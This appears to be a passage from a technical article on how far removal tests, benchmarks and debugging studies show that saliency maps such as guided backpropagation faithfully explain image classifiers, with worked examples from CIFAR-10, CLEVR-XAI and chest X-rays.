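The ROAD test replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four nearest neighbours have weights of 1/6 and the four diagonal neighbours have weights of 1/12. The filled image looks more like an ordinary photograph, so the original network can process it and retraining is largely unnecessary. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first on CIFAR-10, the rankings of explanation methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 when the pixels were filled with a constant colour.

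Plain guided backpropagation still performed badly on CIFAR-10, whether Rong and colleagues removed the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels first. They report exact figures for the SmoothGrad versions, whose values keep their signs. The table shows the original network's accuracy after they filled in half of the pixels. Its accuracy on complete images was 84.5%.

| Smoothed map | Highest-ranked half removed | Lowest-ranked half removed |
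|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 45.6% | 81.0% |
| Guided backpropagation | 64.8% | 59.7% |

For integrated gradients, the highest-ranked half of the pixels mattered far more than the rest, as it should. Guided backpropagation ranked the pixels roughly backwards, since the network did slightly worse without the lower-ranked half than without the higher-ranked half. The signs may again be responsible, because ranking by signed value can put one side of an edge near the top and the other near the bottom. The result still matters because many users display these signed values.

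ROAD does not settle every disagreement between tests. On CIFAR-10, filling in the removed pixels raised the agreement between removing the highest-ranked pixels first and removing the lowest-ranked first, without retraining, from 0.01 to 0.58. On Food-101, the agreement fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' scores on Food-101 were often very close, so small differences could change their order. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead keeps class information out of the mask by choosing the patches to delete independently of the image and its class. It also matches the training images to the altered test images.

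### How far to trust a removal test

The choice of replacement can still decide the outcome. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven explanation methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, which exchange information through a mechanism called attention. They could therefore exclude a patch from attention entirely, with no replacement colour, and compare this with painting patches black, white or the darkest shade in the scan. They measured the network's average confidence as patches were removed or painted over in order of importance, so lower scores are better.

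| Ranking | Patches painted black | Patches taken out of the attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods scored close to a random order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse. With the patches taken out, both methods in the table clearly beat chance. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the order of the best two methods changed with the replacement, but the two methods' confidence intervals overlap widely. The near-random scores with black patches are the more solid finding, and they show that a removal test can miss a real difference between a useful map and a random one.

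The study tested only one network, which was right for only 57% of the test cases, and it did not test either guided method. A convolutional network has no built-in way to remove a patch, so anyone who tests a guided map has to choose what to replace the patch with. A poor score with only one kind of replacement is therefore weak evidence against a map. The evidence against guided backpropagation's ranking of pixels is stronger, because the ranking did badly both when pixels were replaced with a constant colour and the network was retrained, and when pixels were filled in without retraining.

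### Affecting the output and carrying the evidence

Removal tests assume that important pixels are those that affect the output. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, used a linear model to show that these need not be the pixels where the evidence is. In a simple form of their example, a network has to recover a signal $y$ from two inputs,

$$x_1=y+\varepsilon,\qquad x_2=\varepsilon$$

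where $\varepsilon$ is a disturbance unrelated to $y$. The solution is $x_1-x_2=y$, so the weights are $(1,-1)$. The signal is only in $x_1$. The network needs $x_2$ to subtract the disturbance, and $x_2$ alone tells nothing about $y$.

The gradient is $(1,-1)$, so both inputs get attributions of the same magnitude. The model has no ReLU, so guided backpropagation returns the same map. If the gradient and guided backpropagation are supposed to show where the signal is, both fail on this example. But $(1,-1)$ correctly describes what affects the output, since changing $x_2$ by 1 changes the output by 1.

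Guided backpropagation is harder to defend than the gradient because its users want to see the input pattern that made a unit respond, which in this model is in $x_1$ alone. Hooker and colleagues class it among methods with this aim. In a network with ReLUs, unlike the gradient, it also fails to measure effects on the output.

### A task with a known answer

The best evidence for guided backpropagation comes from the CLEVR-XAI benchmark. Arras and colleagues generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question about one object, such as "What colour is the small cube?" The answer depends on that object, so an accurate map should highlight it. The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly.

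Arras and colleagues used two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total brightness that falls on the object in question. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's brightest pixels that fall on that object, counting only as many pixels as the object contains. They also measured how much of the brightness fell on any object rather than the background.

| Method | Mass on the right object | Rank accuracy for the right object | Mass on any object |
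|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Guided backpropagation beat the gradient on every score, and multiplying it by Grad-CAM barely improved the results. Grad-CAM alone scored very badly, which is less surprising given that this network does not end in average pooling.

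These figures show each method at its best, because Arras and colleagues reported only the variant and brightness conversion that scored highest on these same questions. Guided backpropagation scored about 0.10 higher when the backward ReLU was applied throughout the network than when it was applied only in the convolutional layers, whereas DeconvNet scored about 0.15 higher with it only in the convolutional layers. Only guided backpropagation has the forward mask, which may be why it benefits from the backward ReLU in the upper layers.

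More than a quarter of the brightness in guided backpropagation's maps fell on the background, which carries no information about the answer, compared with at most 4% for LRP and integrated gradients. The guided maps therefore marked irrelevant pixels even in a task that suited them.

Arras and colleagues think their results contradict ROAR and the randomization tests, which they consider too far removed from the original network and its task. Their objection to ROAR is reasonable, because ROAR trains a new network. But their own benchmark does not test the weakness that other researchers found in image classifiers. The CLEVR-XAI network combines the question with the image features during the forward pass, before a series of fully connected layers. A different question can therefore activate different ReLUs, and the forward mask then carries the choice of object into the map.

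In an ordinary classifier, the forward mask is the same whether a user asks about "cat" or "dog". The benchmark does not compare maps for different answers to the same question, because Arras and colleagues always explained the answer the network gave. For most of their questions, such a comparison would have been uninformative anyway, since the evidence for "red" and the evidence against "blue" are on the same cube.

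### Can people find a planted fault?

Many people use saliency maps to look for faults in a network, and researchers can test whether the maps reveal faults by deliberately introducing one. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with several kinds of fault. In one case, the background gave away the class, with birds shown against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. In others, some training labels were wrong or the trained weights had been damaged.

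The tested maps could reveal that a network relied on the background, but they could not conclusively identify mislabeled examples. Damaging the weights of the higher layers hardly changed the maps from methods that modify the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation, so those maps could not reveal the damage. Participants asked to judge whether a network was defective relied mainly on its predictions rather than on the maps.

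The background test is easier than real fault-finding because the researchers knew what to look for. A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), tested whether explanations would alert a user who did not know about an artefact. The researchers planted artefacts in the training images and confirmed that the networks relied on them. They found the explanation methods ineffective, especially for artefacts with no distinct shape, such as a blurred background.

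The maps also sometimes gave false positives, indicating that a network relied on an artefact when it did not. This is expected for guided backpropagation if the artefact has sharp edges, because the early filters respond to the edges regardless of what the later layers do with them.

### Chest X-rays

A map that misses the abnormality could direct a radiologist's attention to healthy tissue. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods, including guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, on X-rays showing a collapsed lung or pneumonia. They measured how well the maps located the abnormality, whether the maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and whether they stayed similar between two training runs of the same network design and between two different designs.

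Every method failed at least one of these tests. The location score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the map ranks every pixel of the abnormality above every other pixel. For collapsed lungs, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to outline the abnormality scored 0.404. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a specialised detector scored 0.596.

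A map with a low location score may still be faithful, because a classifier might recognise a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it. But a user who wants to locate the abnormality would do better with the specialised network. Maps that differ between training runs may also be faithful, because two networks with the same accuracy may use different evidence.

Poolpol and colleagues warn that a map may overlap with a lesion because of the structure of the image, without showing the evidence that the network used. An expert's approval of a map therefore doesn't establish that the network relied on the highlighted pixels, which has to be tested on the network itself.

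### What a guided map can support

A non-zero value at a pixel in a guided map shows only that at least one filter in the first convolutional layer whose window includes that pixel was active and received a positive signal in the modified backward pass. A user can reasonably say that the network's early filters responded to a highlighted edge. The map may also suggest what to test next.

A guided backpropagation map cannot show why the network chose one class over another, because the maps for two classes are often nearly the same. A dark area in the map also does not show that the network ignored that part of the image, since the backward ReLU may have removed evidence against the class.

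A classifier might look for pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, one of which treats the most serious cases and puts a metal marker with its initials in the corner of each image. The classifier could learn to use the marker as a shortcut. The marker's crisp letters will probably activate the early filters whether or not the network uses the marker, so the guided map may highlight them either way.

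Three small networks illustrate the problem. Let $l$ be the evidence from the lungs and $m$ the response to the marker, which is 2 when the marker is present and 0 when it is absent.

| Pneumonia score | Guided value at the marker | Change in score when the marker is removed |
|---|---|---|
| $l+0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m)$ | 0.5 | −1 |
| $l+0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m)$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $l-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m)$ | 0 | +1 |

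The marker is equally bright for the network that relies on it and for the one in which its effects cancel. It is dark for the network in which it counts as evidence against pneumonia. A radiologist who saw only the three maps would wrongly suspect the second network of using the marker as a shortcut and miss that the third one does.

Removing the marker gives the right answer in all three cases. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that one should test whether a region supports a prediction by changing the image and measuring the response. The paper's method searches directly for a small set of regions that keeps the score high when the rest of the image is masked. The search needs no gradients, but its result depends on what replaces the masked regions. Because the search optimises the network's response to masked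 images, good results on insertion and deletion tests are less surprising than they would be for a method that doesn't use those responses.

A simple check for the X-ray classifier is to erase the marker from many images and fill the gap with the surrounding background, then do the same to an equally large patch elsewhere as a control. If erasing the marker changes the pneumonia score clearly more than erasing the control patch, the network relies on the marker. Swapping markers between hospitals is a useful second check because the altered images still look like the training images.

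To test whether a region affects the choice between two classes, the researcher has to measure the change in the difference between their logits. If removing the marker lowers the logits for "pneumonia" and "healthy" by the same amount, it has not affected the choice between them. Showing that the network ignores a region takes more evidence than showing that it uses one. A single large change in the score is enough to show use, but the researcher has to vary the region in many ways and on many images before a lack of change is good evidence that the network ignores it.
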